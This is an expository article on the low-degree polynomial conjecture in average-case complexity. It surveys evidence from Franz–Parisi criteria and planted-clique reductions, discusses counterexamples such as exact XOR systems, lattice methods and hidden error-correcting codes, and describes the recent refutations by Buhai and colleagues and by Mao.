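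Bandeira and colleagues use this equivalence to rule out local Markov chains, a widely used type of algorithm. A local Markov chain moves at random through the possible signals in small steps and, in the long run, visits each candidate v in proportion to exp(β·v·Y), where Y is the data and β controls how strongly the chain favours candidates that fit the data. If the hidden signal is uniform over a finite, symmetric set and the low-degree norm stays bounded at degree D, then from some starting points the chain needs a number of steps exponential in D before its overlap with the true signal exceeds the cutoff.

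The reason is that the candidates just above the cutoff have far less total weight than those below it, and a chain that moves in small steps has to pass through them. The result has some limits:

- It covers the worst starting point, so a chain with a better start might succeed.
- If β equals the true signal strength, the low-degree bound has to hold at a signal about √2 times stronger. If overlaps are never negative, it only has to hold for a slightly stronger signal.
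- It requires Gaussian noise.

Local chains can also fail where other methods succeed. Wein reports that a classical Markov chain for planted clique fails for all k ≪ n, which covers most of the easy regime. Such a chain's failure is therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard.

The link between the low-degree and Franz–Parisi criteria is weaker outside Gaussian noise. For planted subgraphs and other sparse signals, Bandeira and colleagues proved only that a bounded Franz–Parisi average implies a low-degree bound. They also found problems where the Franz–Parisi criterion gives the wrong computational threshold.

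One cause is that the ordinary overlap u·v may measure the similarity of two signals poorly. *An Optimized Franz-Parisi Criterion and its Equivalence with SQ Lower Bounds* (Chen, Misiakiewicz and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows the criterion to discard any sufficiently rare set of pairs, subject to a symmetry condition. It proves that this version is equivalent to bounds on the statistical dimension, up to small losses in the number of samples, if the correlations between signals satisfy a certain inequality.

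The inequality holds for Gaussian noise, sparse signals, non-Gaussian component analysis and convex truncation, where the task is to detect whether Gaussian samples all come from an unknown convex region. For convex truncation, it is equivalent to the Gaussian correlation inequality, which mathematicians posed in 1972 and Thomas Royen proved in 2014. Chen and colleagues use this equivalence to give the first formal evidence that the best known fast method for convex truncation uses as few samples as possible.

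By the theorem of Brennan and colleagues, the new criterion also matches low-degree bounds in noisy problems. The advantage, the statistical dimension and the Franz–Parisi criterion all measure how strongly two random signals resemble each other in the data, excluding the rarest pairs. Their agreement on a threshold is therefore little more than one piece of evidence.

### Reductions from planted clique

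Reductions give more independent evidence. A reduction from planted clique is a fast algorithm that turns a random graph into pure noise for another problem, and a graph with a planted clique into data with that problem's signal. It must do this without being told which kind of graph it has. Any fast test for the second problem would then also detect planted cliques. If the planted clique conjecture is true, the reduction rules out all polynomial-time algorithms for the second problem.

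Adding resampling noise to a planted clique is a very simple reduction. Harder reductions have to change the type of noise and the shape of the signal, and they work best for problems that resemble planted clique. To reach more problems, researchers start from other assumptions, such as the hardness of a version of planted clique that reveals some information about the clique's position. Some of these assumptions are supported mainly by low-degree bounds, so the resulting evidence is only partly independent of such bounds. Other reductions start from worst-case lattice problems, which are a standard basis for cryptography. According to Wein, reductions have not yet reproduced the sharp thresholds that low-degree polynomials predict.

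Recent work connects the two approaches more directly. Nagda and Raghavendra (2025), in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, assume the planted clique conjecture and ask how well a polynomial-time test can do in the hard regime, where k = n^(1/2−α) for a fixed α > 0. They prove that the sum of its error probabilities is at least about

1 − k²/(2√π·n).

For a million vertices and k = 100, this is 0.997. The edge-count test has the same error to leading order, so no polynomial-time test is noticeably better than counting edges. Hirahara and Shimizu earlier proved a similar limit on the gain over guessing, but with an extra factor of n^γ for an arbitrarily small γ > 0.

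The same method applies to modified planted distributions. Suppose that a modified distribution P′ makes no graph more than polynomially more likely than the ordinary planted clique distribution does, and that a suitable noise process then changes P′ while roughly preserving the clique size. If the planted clique conjecture holds, any polynomial-time test beats guessing by at most about the low-degree advantage at a large constant degree, plus a term that shrinks as the degree rises. For these problems, a low-degree bound therefore implies that all polynomial-time tests fail, assuming only the planted clique conjecture.

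Nagda and Raghavendra use this to build harder versions of planted clique. They first adjust the probabilities of the planted graphs slightly to make the low-degree advantage as small as they want, and then add the noise. The resulting graphs still contain cliques of size n^(1/2−α), and a polynomial-time algorithm can generate them. But for any constant c, they can choose the distribution so that no polynomial-time test beats guessing by more than n^(−c).

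## Which problems are easy although low-degree polynomials fail?

Fast algorithms solve several problems on which low-degree polynomials fail. Most of these do not contradict Hopkins's conjecture because they violate one of its conditions, and Mao uses them to explain why the conditions are there. One of them did refute Hopkins's wording for real-valued data, and the fix was to require a stricter kind of noise.

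| Problem | Missing condition | Fast method |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equations modulo 2 | noise | Gaussian elimination |
| Hidden ±1 vector in a random subspace | noise | lattice basis reduction |
| Corrupted word from a binary code | relabelling invariance | decoding |
| Noisy equations with a special structure | relabelling invariance | decoding |
| Code hidden in the digits of real numbers | noise in every entry | decoding |
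| Matrix with one positive eigenvalue | independent null entries | largest eigenvalue |
| Samples concentrated on a small subspace | independent null entries | comparing samples |

### Exact equations modulo 2

In the 3-XOR problem, the data are m equations in n unknown bits, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, with sums taken modulo 2. Each equation contains three of the unknowns, chosen at random. Under Q, every right-hand side is a coin flip. Under P, a hidden assignment satisfies all the equations.

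A system of four equations shows what a test can use:

- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = b₁
- x₁ + x₄ + x₅ = b₂
- x₂ + x₄ + x₆ = b₃
- x₃ + x₅ + x₆ = b₄

Every variable appears exactly twice, so the left-hand sides add up to 0 whatever the variables are. Under P, the right-hand sides must also add up to 0, while under Q they add up to 1 with probability 1/2. Such a set of equations is called a dependency.

Low-degree polynomials can only use short dependencies. If a set of equations contains no dependency, its right-hand sides are independent coin flips under P too. Each term of a degree-D polynomial involves at most D right-hand sides, so its mean is the same under both distributions unless some dependency has at most D equations.

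Short dependencies are rare when m is much smaller than n^(3/2). A dependency of t equations has 3t places for variables, and each variable fills at least two of them, so it contains at most 3t/2 different variables. There are about n^(3t/2) ways to choose the variables, and a given equation is in the system with probability of order m/n³, so the expected number of dependencies of t equations is of order (m/n^(3/2))^t. With a million variables, n^(3/2) is a billion. If there are two million equations, a more careful version of this count shows that the shortest dependency almost certainly has more than 20,000 equations. In that case, no polynomial of degree up to 20,000 can tell P from Q.

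Gaussian elimination finds long dependencies as easily as short ones. If m is larger than n, there are at least m − n independent dependencies, and under Q they all hold with probability at most 2^−(m−n). With twenty more equations than variables, the false alarm rate is below one in a million. The test needs about a million equations, while low-degree polynomials need about a billion.

A little noise makes this test fail. Suppose that 1% of the right-hand sides are replaced by fresh coin flips. A dependency of 20,000 equations contains no replaced right-hand side with probability 0.99^20,000, or about 10^−87, and otherwise its right-hand sides sum to a random bit. An algorithm could solve random subsets of slightly more than n equations until it finds one without errors, but this takes polynomial time only if the error rate is at most of order log n/n, which here is about 14 errors per million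 equations.

Wein reports that researchers believe the noisy problem is hard for any fixed noise rate when m ≪ n^(3/2). He therefore calls n^(3/2) a "robust" threshold, which may be more meaningful than the true threshold of the exact problem. Sum-of-squares, statistical queries and methods from statistical physics also wrongly predict that the exact problem is hard.

This defence is convincing. Hopkins discussed the example in his thesis, so the noise condition was not added later to save the conjecture, and real measurements rarely satisfy equations exactly. However, a low-degree bound is only weak evidence that a problem without noise is hard.

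### A hidden vector of signs

Another exception, closer to ordinary statistics, is the spiked cumulant model with random signs in the limit β → ∞. Each sample then has a component of exactly +1 or −1 along the hidden direction u and independent Gaussian components in all perpendicular directions. If we write n samples as the rows of a matrix, its d columns span a subspace that contains the vector of hidden signs, so the task is equivalent to finding a ±1 vector in an otherwise random subspace.

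Low-degree polynomials need about d² samples for this problem. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers both the signs and the direction exactly from d + 1 samples. This sample count is almost the best possible, because no method can reliably recover the direction from d − 1 samples.

The idea is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose that the three samples are (0.2, 1.1), (−1.4, −0.2) and (2.2, −0.4). Any three vectors in the plane satisfy a linear relation, and here it is

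2·(0.2, 1.1) + 5·(−1.4, −0.2) + 3·(2.2, −0.4) = (0, 0).

The relation also holds for the components along u, which are all +1 or −1. So some choice of signs must make ±2 ± 5 ± 3 equal to zero. The only solution, up to flipping all the signs, is 2 − 5 + 3 = 0, so the signs are +, − and +. Solving for u with these signs gives u = (0.6, 0.8). If the samples were pure noise, the coefficients would be arbitrary real numbers, and no choice of signs would make them cancel.

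For d = 1,000 there are 2^1001 sign patterns, too many to try, so the algorithm uses lattice basis reduction. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of some given vectors, and the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm (LLL) finds a fairly short vector in a lattice in polynomial time. Each vector in this lattice lists d + 1 integers, followed by the sum of the integers times their coefficients, multiplied by a very large number. The vector is very long unless the sum is almost exactly zero, so a short vector reveals the signs.

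The method needs extremely precise data. LLL is only guaranteed to find a vector within a factor of about 2^(d/2) of the shortest, so the coefficients must have enough digits to exclude all other lists of whole numbers with entries up to that size. There are roughly 2^(d²/2) such lists, so each coefficient needs about 500,000 binary digits when d = 1,000.

Now suppose each hidden component is off by about 0.001. The correct signs no longer give a sum of zero, and about 10^298 wrong patterns give sums just as small. With more samples, exhaustive search could still find the right pattern, but Zadik and colleagues point out that LLL fails once the noise reaches an inverse power of d. Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane independently found a similar algorithm that uses 2d samples and tolerates noise exponentially small in d.

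Other evidence that the noisy problem is hard does not depend on low-degree polynomials. It comes from a related problem, in which the hidden component takes many equally spaced values instead of two. Zadik and colleagues solve the exact version of this problem with d + 1 samples. With inverse-polynomial noise, it is provably hard if certain worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, a standard assumption in cryptography.

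The method also depends on the hidden components being discrete. If only a fraction ρ of them are non-zero, all equal to ±1/√ρ, a spectral method needs about ρ²d² samples, or 10,000 for d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, while LLL needs 1,001. *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (2021) notes that if the non-zero components are Gaussian, the spectral method still works but LLL doesn't apply. *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (2023) notes that LLL also beats the statistical query lower bound for the sparse problem.

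*Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* concludes that the algorithm does not undermine the low-degree method, because the conjecture has always been limited to noisy problems. This is correct, and the lattice evidence makes the defence stronger here than for XOR equations. But before 2021 researchers believed that this exact problem required d² samples, largely because of low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds, so the noise condition is evidently easy to overlook. Planted clique, the field's standard example, doesn't meet the condition either.

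### Codes without symmetry

Error-correcting codes can tolerate noise that makes Gaussian elimination fail. A linear code is the set of all bit strings that satisfy certain parity checks, each requiring some set of bits to sum to 0 modulo 2. If an XOR system has an exact solution, its right-hand sides form a codeword of the linear code whose parity checks are the linear dependencies among the left-hand sides. Noise in the equations corrupts this codeword, so detecting a noisy XOR system means recognising a corrupted codeword. Nobody knows a fast way to do that for random equations, but some codes have fast decoders.

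Holmgren and Wein built their example without relabelling invariance from an error-correcting code with an efficient decoder. Each of the code's parity checks involves too many bits for a low-degree polynomial to compute. For strings of 21,504 bits, every polynomial of degree up to 716 has the same mean under the planted distribution P and the null distribution Q. The proof allows one bit in 240 to be resampled, which changes about 45 bits. The test runs the decoder and answers "planted" if the result is a codeword that differs from the data in at most 179 places. A string of coin flips is this close to some codeword with probability below 10^−51. The test would work even if an adversary chose which bits to change.

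The usual defence of the low-degree conjecture is that the code is artificial, whereas typical statistical problems look the same after relabelling. This is a fair point. The example shows that noise alone does not make the low-degree prediction reliable, but it leaves open whether a similar example exists that also looks the same after relabelling.

### Noisy equations on expanders

A more recent example concerns noisy k-XOR, a problem that researchers had expected to be hard. Each of M equations contains k of N variables, and each right-hand side is wrong with probability η. The left-hand sides are fixed and known.

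Evidence that this problem is hard usually comes from expansion, the property that any small set of equations contains many different variables. Suppose that, for every t up to some limit T, any t equations contain more than kt/2 different variables. The t equations have only kt places for variables, so at least one variable appears exactly once, and the equations can't form a dependency. All polynomials of degree up to T then fail, and sum-of-squares fails up to a degree of the same order. Several researchers had conjectured that expansion alone makes the noisy problem hard. One proposed encryption scheme relies on a version of this assumption with arithmetic modulo a large prime.

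Błasiok, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*, disproved a strong form of this conjecture for arithmetic modulo 2. They use one equation for each string v of s bits, so M = 2^s. Each variable has a short list of linear conditions on v and appears in exactly those equations whose v meets all of them. For example, a variable with the conditions v₁ = 1 and v₂ + v₃ = 0 appears in the equations for which

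v₁ · (1 + v₂ + v₃) = 1.

The left side of this formula is a polynomial in the bits of v, modulo 2, and its degree is the number of conditions. Without noise, the right-hand side of equation v is a sum of such polynomials, so it is also a low-degree polynomial in the bits of v (not in the data, as in the low-degree conjecture). The value tables of these polynomials are the codewords of Reed–Muller codes, and there are fast decoders that correct a large share of random errors in them.

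It remained to find a graph of this form that also expands. Błasiok and colleagues showed that a known family of expanders, which Venkatesan Guruswami, Christopher Umans and Salil Vadhan had constructed in 2009, has exactly the right structure. They proved two results:

- With an error rate of 1/3, a test that runs in time polynomial in M succeeds. The number of equations is quasi-polynomial in N, about 2^(log² N) up to a constant in the exponent.
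- With only polynomially many equations, a similar test succeeds at an error rate of N^−c for any fixed c > 0. This result depends on an unproved conjecture about how well Reed–Muller codes recover lost bits.

In both cases, low-degree polynomials fail up to degree N^(1−α) for any small constant α. In the first result, this degree is larger than any power of log M, far beyond the logarithmic degree required by Hopkins's conjecture. An error rate of 1/3 is also a lot of noise, equivalent to resampling two thirds of the equations.

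The instances are too large to be practical. If the constant in the exponent were 1, a system with 1,024 variables would have 2^100 equations. The number of variables per equation also grows like a power of log N, whereas most earlier work keeps it fixed. Błasiok and colleagues know of no compelling reason why this growth should make the problem easier.

They acknowledge that their construction lacks the symmetry that the conjecture requires. The conjecture can therefore be defended in the same way as for Holmgren and Wein's code, but the defence is less satisfying here. Researchers had proposed the hardness of noisy XOR on every good expander as an assumption in its own right, partly because of low-degree bounds. For random equations, the low-degree prediction still matches the best known algorithms.

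### Noise that spares the digits

The real-valued example of Holmgren and Wein relies on resampling leaving most numbers unchanged. Suppose the data are n = 2^20 (about a million) numbers between 0 and 1. The first 20 binary digits of each number encode a position from 1 to n, and the next 20 encode a symbol. Under Q the numbers are uniformly random, so the positions and symbols are random too.

Under P, the construction begins with a random Reed–Solomon codeword, which lists the values of a polynomial over a finite field at n points. Each number gets a random position and a symbol. If no other number has the same position, the symbol is the codeword's symbol at that position. Otherwise, it is random. About 37% of the positions occur exactly once, and the test treats the rest as missing.

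A Reed–Solomon decoder can fill in missing symbols and correct wrong ones at once if the number of missing symbols plus twice the number of wrong ones stays below a limit. With 0.38% of the numbers resampled, the decoder still works if the polynomial has degree n/4. At that degree, any n/4 of the numbers are exactly independent and uniform under P. The example also meets the symmetry condition, since each number carries its own position.

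Holmgren and Wein instead proposed Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which mixes a little fresh Gaussian noise into every entry. At noise level δ = 0.01, each entry typically moves by about 0.1, which destroys all but the first few binary digits.

The two kinds of noise also affect polynomials differently. Resampling 1% of the entries preserves 99% of the mean of any function of a single entry, however complicated. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise multiplies the mean of a Hermite polynomial of degree m by (1−δ)^(m/2). For δ = 0.01 this factor is 0.95 at degree 10 and 0.007 at degree 1,000, so the noise nearly removes the mean of a high-degree polynomial, whether it depends on one entry or many.

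This repair is reasonable because real measurements have errors in every entry, and it is the natural counterpart of resampling entries when the data are bits. It rules out the digit trick but not counterexamples to the conjecture in bits, because those carry over to Gaussian data.

### A small positive eigenvalue

Many applications of the low-degree method have null distributions with dependent entries, which Hopkins's conjecture doesn't cover. The eigenvalue example of Buhai and colleagues shows what can go wrong there. The data are an n × n matrix of the form

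M = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + … + λ_m u_m u_mᵀ,

where the u_i are vectors of independent standard Gaussians and m is proportional to n. Under Q, each λ_i is uniform between −1 and 0 with a small probability γ, of order (log n)²/n, and otherwise it is 0. Under P, one of the λ_i is instead a small positive number, λ* = γ log n.

A matrix from Q never has a positive eigenvalue, but a matrix from P almost always does. The test computes the largest eigenvalue and outputs "planted" if it is positive. For n = m = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, about 190 of the λ_i are between −1 and 0, and λ* is about 0.0026.

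Low-degree polynomials fail here because λ* is so close to zero. Both distributions are unchanged by rotations, and Buhai and colleagues use this to show that the best polynomial test is in effect a sum q(λ₁) + … + q(λ_m), where q is a polynomial in one variable. To detect the planted value, q would have to be much larger at 0.0026 than it typically is between −1 and 0, and only a high-degree polynomial can change that abruptly. The advantage goes to zero for every degree up to n^(1/3) divided by a power of log n.

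The trace argument, which explains why logarithmic degree is usually enough for spectral methods, leads to the same conclusion. If we add 1 to every λ_i, most of them become 1 and the planted one becomes 1.0026. Then p must be above 5,000 for the planted term to dominate a sum of p-th powers over a million terms, whereas log₂ n is only 20.

Buhai and colleagues show that the test still works under one kind of noise, which replaces the planted matrix M by (1−ε)M + εM₀, where M₀ is a fresh matrix from Q. Since M₀ has few non-zero λ_i, it contributes little along the planted direction. In that direction, the positive part is larger than the negative part by a factor of order (1−ε) log n, so the test works for every fixed ε below 1 once n is large. They also prove that the low-degree bound still holds when ε = 1/2 and the null matrices get the same noise.

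The null entries are dependent, which is one defense of the low-degree method. The kind of noise also matters. The entries of M have typical size of order log n. Independent Gaussian noise added to every entry, at a fixed fraction of this size, has a largest eigenvalue of order √n·log n. The planted eigenvalue is only of order (log n)³, so for large n this noise would hide it. Wein notes that in the usual spiked models with Gaussian noise, a spectral method that succeeds by a vanishing margin stops working once constant noise pushes the signal below the threshold.

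The example still refutes the claim, which many papers make in passing, that polynomials of logarithmic degree capture spectral methods. These polynomials do so only when the eigenvalue that carries the signal is separated from the others by a constant factor.

### Samples near a small subspace

Robust subspace recovery is a standard problem in which a small fraction of the samples lie on an unknown low-dimensional subspace. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) studies a version with m samples in n dimensions. Under Q, each sample is λ·g, where g is a vector of n independent standard Gaussians and λ is another standard Gaussian, drawn afresh for each sample. The samples have random directions, and their lengths vary widely because λ is often close to zero.

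In the simplest planted distribution, each sample is exactly zero with probability α and otherwise comes from Q. The obvious test is to check whether any sample is exactly zero, which never happens under Q. Under the planted distribution, with α = 0.001 and 6,900 samples, about seven samples are zero on average, and the probability that none are is 0.1%.

Low-degree polynomials fail because Q already contains short samples. Let f be a polynomial of one sample with f(0) = 0. Replacing a fraction α of the samples by zero lowers the mean of f by the same fraction, so the advantage depends on how large the mean can be relative to the standard deviation. For the squared length, the mean is n and the standard deviation is about 1.4n, a ratio of about 0.7. For ordinary Gaussian vectors, the ratio would be √(n/2), or about 22 for n = 1,000, because nearly all such vectors have about the same length.

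Jia and Vijayaraghavan prove that under Q the ratio is at most of order √D for every polynomial of degree D. For m samples this gives

Adv_D² ≤ (1 + C²α²D)^m − 1

for some constant C. The bound stays constant as long as D is at most of order 1/(α²m), or about 145 in the example. If α = n^−c and m = n^c·log n, the degree can be as large as a constant times n^c/log n, far more than logarithmic.

In another version, the planted samples lie on a hidden line through the origin. The first k moments then match those of Q exactly, for k up to order √(log n/log log n). This bound is weaker because the degree is below log n. The test scales every sample to length 1 and looks for two that are nearly parallel. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of about 0.03, so such pairs hardly ever arise by chance. The test still works if an adversary shifts each sample by up to one sixteenth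 of its length. It also works if any fixed fraction of the samples, below 100%, is redrawn from Q, provided there are enough samples.

Jia and Vijayaraghavan conclude that low-degree polynomials do not capture algorithms based on anti-concentration, the property that a well-spread distribution rarely puts many samples in a tiny region. They also conjecture that the line version is hard for statistical query algorithms, which can only use averages of functions of one sample. The point version is easy for these algorithms, since one query can estimate the share of samples near the origin. The equivalence theorem between statistical queries and low-degree polynomials doesn't apply to the point version, because the theorem assumes that very high-degree functions of a few samples are useless.

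One defence of the conjecture is that the null entries are dependent, because the coordinates of each sample share the factor λ. The samples themselves are independent of one another. Jia and Vijayaraghavan answer that the null distribution is invariant under rotations, a natural symmetry for this problem, and that it gets closer to a product distribution as m grows relative to n.

The noise condition is a better defence of the conjecture, at least for the point version. No standard noise exists for this null distribution, and redrawing whole samples leaves the remaining zeros in place. But if the noise shifts every sample by about a tenth of the typical length, the seven planted samples mix with about 550 ordinary samples that are equally short. The number of those ordinary samples varies by about 22 by chance, so no test could detect seven more. The point version is easy only under noise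 that barely moves samples near the origin. Even so, it is a simple problem about ordinary samples, and anyone who applied the low-degree method to it without checking the conditions would get the wrong answer.

### Heavy-tailed noise

The advantage is defined using means and variances, which some distributions do not have. For example, 10,000 measurements might have Cauchy noise, which has no mean because its tails are so heavy, with every measurement 0.1 higher under P than under Q. No polynomial other than a constant has a finite variance under Q, so the low-degree calculation cannot find the signal. But about 5,317 measurements are positive under P, compared with 5,000 ± 50 under Q, so counting the positive measurements reliably distinguishes P from Q.

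This example does not contradict Hopkins's conjecture, because his version uses coordinate degree, which allows any function of a single entry, and the count of positive measurements has coordinate degree 1. Wein describes another problem of this type, due to Dmitriy Kunisky, in which the null entries are not independent and identically distributed. In practice, cutting off extreme values before calculating the advantage usually avoids this difficulty.

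### Broadcasting on trees

In the broadcasting problem, the root of a tree has a random label, and each vertex passes its label to its children with random errors. The task is to infer the root's label from the labels of the N leaves. This is a recovery problem, and the leaf labels are dependent because the leaves share ancestors.

Suppose every vertex has b children, and each child copies its parent's label with probability λ and otherwise gets a random one. Counting the leaf labels works for estimating the root's label if bλ² is above 1, which is the Kesten–Stigum condition again. With two labels, b = 3 and λ = 0.5, bλ² is 0.75, and after 20 levels the correlation between the leaf count and the root's label has dropped to about 0.03.

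Belief propagation does better in some cases with many labels, where it succeeds at some values of bλ² below 1. Starting from the leaves, it calculates the probabilities of each vertex's label from those of its children. It takes linear time and uses the information in the leaves optimally, so it succeeds whenever any method can.

*Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* (Huang and Mossel, 2024) proves that below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, every polynomial of degree O(log N) has vanishing correlation with the root. Their follow-up, *Optimal Low degree hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* (2025), extends this result to polynomials whose degree is a power of N, and presents the problem as a counterexample to the belief that low-degree bounds imply computational hardness.

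Wein answers that the problem has a different structure from those in Hopkins's conjecture, and that the Kesten–Stigum threshold is still meaningful because it is the limit for a form of robust reconstruction, in which the leaf labels are noisy. This defence is weaker than the one for XOR equations, where 1% noise is enough to make Gaussian elimination fail. Robust reconstruction allows arbitrarily strong noise on the leaves, so the threshold does not show that belief propagation fails when the leaves are only slightly noisy. A better reason to set the example aside is that belief propagation follows the known tree level by level, through as many steps as the tree is deep, while problems with a symmetric signal in independent noise have no such structure to follow.

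## Is the conjecture itself false?

Yes. Most known exceptions break one of the conditions in Hopkins's conjecture, but two counterexamples meet all of them. In May 2025, Rares-Darius Buhai, Jun-Ting Hsieh, Aayush Jain and Pravesh Kothari disproved the wider form of the conjecture, which covers running times beyond polynomial. In July 2026, Songtao Mao disproved the standard form, which concerns polynomial time.

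Both counterexamples hide an error-correcting code in a graph. Any small set of edges then behaves exactly like coin flips, so low-degree polynomials fail completely, but an algorithm that uses the algebra of the code can detect the code despite the noise. Researchers in the field have accepted the refutations. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (Chen and Li, 2026) concludes from them that a low-degree bound does not in general rule out fast algorithms, even on noisy data. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (2026) describes the standard polynomial-time form of the conjecture as disproved.

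### A polynomial hidden in a graph

Buhai and colleagues use a Reed–Solomon code, in which each codeword is a list of a polynomial's values. The arithmetic is done in a finite field, a finite set of numbers with its own rules for adding, multiplying and dividing. A field with 2^20 elements suits a graph with n = 2^20 vertices (about a million), and each element takes 20 bits.

The recipe for a planted graph of this size is:

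1. Draw a random polynomial p of degree below m by choosing its m coefficients at random from the field.
2. Pick 40 code vertices, and make half of all the vertices data vertices.
3. Give each data vertex a random field element α and the value β = p(α). If several data vertices have the same α, replace their values of β by random elements.
4. Write the 40 bits of α and β into the data vertex's 40 connections to the code vertices, with an edge for each 1 and no edge for each 0.
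5. Decide all other edges by coin flips, and rename the vertices at random.

Low-degree polynomials of the graph cannot detect p. The values of a random p at any m distinct points are independent and uniformly random, because exactly one polynomial of degree below m takes any given m values at those points. A set of fewer than m edges involves fewer than m data vertices, so its entries are independent coin flips, as they are under Q. The advantage is therefore exactly zero up to degree m − 1.

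To detect the code, the test guesses the 40 code vertices and their order. For each guess, it reads a pair (α, β) from the edges of every other vertex and drops the pairs whose α occurs more than once. It then looks for a polynomial of degree below m that passes through unusually many of the remaining pairs.

Suppose that m = 40,000 and that the noise resamples 1% of the entries. When the guess is right, about 386,000 vertices have an α that no other vertex shares, and about half of these are data vertices. A data vertex keeps all its 40 bits with probability at least 0.99^40, or 67%. So about 129,000 pairs, a third of the total, lie on the hidden polynomial.

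Ordinary decoding needs more than half of the pairs to be correct. List decoding works with fewer because it is allowed to return a short list of candidates instead of a single answer. An algorithm that Venkatesan Guruswami and Madhu Sudan published in the late 1990s finds every polynomial of degree up to m that passes through more than √(N·m) of N given points. Here that threshold is about 124,000 points, and p passes through more, so the algorithm finds p. In pure noise, some polynomial passes through any 40,000 of the pairs, but the probability that one passes through 124,000 is negligible, even across all possible guesses.

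More noise lowers the degree up to which the example works. At a noise rate of 10%, only about 1.5% of the data vertices keep all their bits, and m can be at most about 20. In general, for a small noise rate ε, the fraction of data vertices that keep all their bits is about n^(−2.9ε). The decoder works only if the square of the number of surviving pairs exceeds about n·m, so m can be as large as about n^(1−6ε).

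### Why the first refutation left polynomial time open

In the example, there are about n^40, or 10^241, ways to choose 40 vertices in order. For general n, the construction needs about 2 log₂ n code vertices, so the test takes quasi-polynomial time, n^O(log n).

Since the advantage is zero up to degree n^(1−6ε), the wider form of the conjecture implies that every successful test takes nearly exponential time. The decoding test refutes this because it runs in quasi-polynomial time. But the standard form only rules out polynomial-time tests, so it is consistent with a quasi-polynomial test, as it is for planted clique.

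Buhai and colleagues shortened the search but could not make it polynomial. In an array with an entry for every triple of vertices, each data vertex's 20 bits fit into a 5 × 5 block, so the test has to guess only 20 vertices instead of 40. For arrays with k indices, the time is n to the power of about (log n)^(1/(k−1)). The exponent grows more slowly with n when k is larger, but it still grows for any fixed k.

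The search is slow because the few code vertices are hidden among n others. Buhai and colleagues avoid this search in a rectangular version of the problem, where the data are a three-way array with two short sides of length about √(log n) and one long side of length n. The three sides represent different kinds of items, so the natural symmetry condition permutes each side separately. The code occupies the short sides, and the test only has to find the order of the items on them. The number of possible orders grows more slowly than any power of n, so the test runs in polynomial time.

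Folding the bits into two short sides makes the search fast. A flat table with 2 log₂ n short rows would have about n^(2 log log n) possible row orders, which is too many to search quickly.

This version refutes the natural generalization of Hopkins's conjecture to several kinds of items, such as the samples and coordinates of the spiked Wishart model. It does not refute the conjecture itself, which requires P to be symmetric under permutations of a single set of items.

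Buhai and colleagues also described what a polynomial-time counterexample for graphs could look like. It would need a code whose codewords look uniform on every small set of entries, and a fast list decoder that works after noise and an unknown relabelling. Songtao Mao's construction meets looser versions of these two requirements, since his test recognises the code without decoding it.

### Giving every vertex the same role

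Mao's construction has no special vertices to find. Each vertex i gets a hidden point x_i, which is a string of m bits, where m is a constant multiple of log n. From this point the construction computes a much longer string

v_i = (f₁(x_i), f₂(x_i), …, f_K(x_i)),

using K fixed functions. Each function is a polynomial modulo 2 of degree at most r in the bits of the point. For r = 3, one example is x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₅. These polynomials form a Reed–Muller code, the family that Błasiok and colleagues used to solve noisy equations on expanders. There are about m^r/r! monomials to choose from, so K can be of order (log n)^r.

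Mao needs K functions such that every sum of one or more of them has a bias of at most n^−3 in absolute value. The bias of a function is the share of points where it equals 0 minus the share where it equals 1, so a balanced function has bias 0. The function x₁x₂x₃ is 0 on seven eighths of all points and has bias 3/4. In 2012, Ido Ben-Eliezer, Rani Hod and Shachar Lovett proved that almost all polynomials of degree r have a tiny bias. A random choice of functions will therefore almost always work if K is a small enough fraction of the number of monomials.

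The next step is to choose the n points so that any L = K/(4 log₂ n) of the strings v_i are linearly independent modulo 2, meaning that no non-empty subset of them adds up to zero. If the bits of the strings were coin flips, a given group of w strings would add up to zero with probability 2^−K. The small bias guarantees that the true probability is larger by at most n^(−3w). Since there are at most n^w groups of w strings, randomly chosen points almost always leave no group of up to L strings that adds up to zero.

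Using all 2^m points would not work. For r = 3, every polynomial of degree 3 sums to zero modulo 2 over the 16 points obtained by varying four of the bits and fixing the rest, so the strings for those points also sum to zero. The n chosen points can avoid these groups because they are such a small fraction of all the points.

The edges come from a random table M with an independent coin flip M_ab for every pair of positions a < b. For two strings u and v, let

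B(u, v) = sum over a < b of M_ab·(u_a·v_b + u_b·v_a), modulo 2.

Vertices i and j have an edge if B(v_i, v_j) = 1. B is an alternating bilinear form, which means that it is linear in each argument, so B(u + u′, v) = B(u, v) + B(u′, v), and that B(u, u) is always 0. Finally, the construction renames the vertices at random, which makes the planted distribution invariant under relabelling.

Mao also gives a more explicit choice of functions, with m = 12 log₂ n. For n = 2^20 and r = 3, each hidden point then has 240 bits, each string has 410,640 bits, and any 5,133 strings are linearly independent.

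### Why small sets of edges look like coin flips

A triangle shows why linear independence matters. Suppose that three vertices have strings v₁, v₂ and v₃ = v₁ + v₂. Then

B(v₁, v₃) = B(v₁, v₁) + B(v₁, v₂) = B(v₁, v₂),

and B(v₂, v₃) equals the same value. The three possible edges would be all present or all absent, and a polynomial of degree 2 could detect this. If the strings are linearly independent, no such relation exists.

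The general argument covers any t edges with 2t ≤ L. These edges touch at most 2t vertices, whose strings are linearly independent, so we can change coordinates to give each string a single 1, in its own position. The table M is still uniformly random in the new coordinates. The value of B on two of these strings is now a single entry of M, and different edges correspond to different entries. The t edges are therefore independent coin flips, as under Q, and resampling some of them does not change this.

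The advantage is thus exactly zero up to degree L/2, which is of order (log n)^(r−1). In the example with a million vertices, every set of up to 2,566 edges is perfectly random. The conjecture requires a degree of at least (log n)^(1+c). Taking r = 3 meets this requirement, since the degree is then of order (log n)². With r = 2 the degree would be only a constant multiple of log n, which is too low. A large enough r gives any fixed power of log n.

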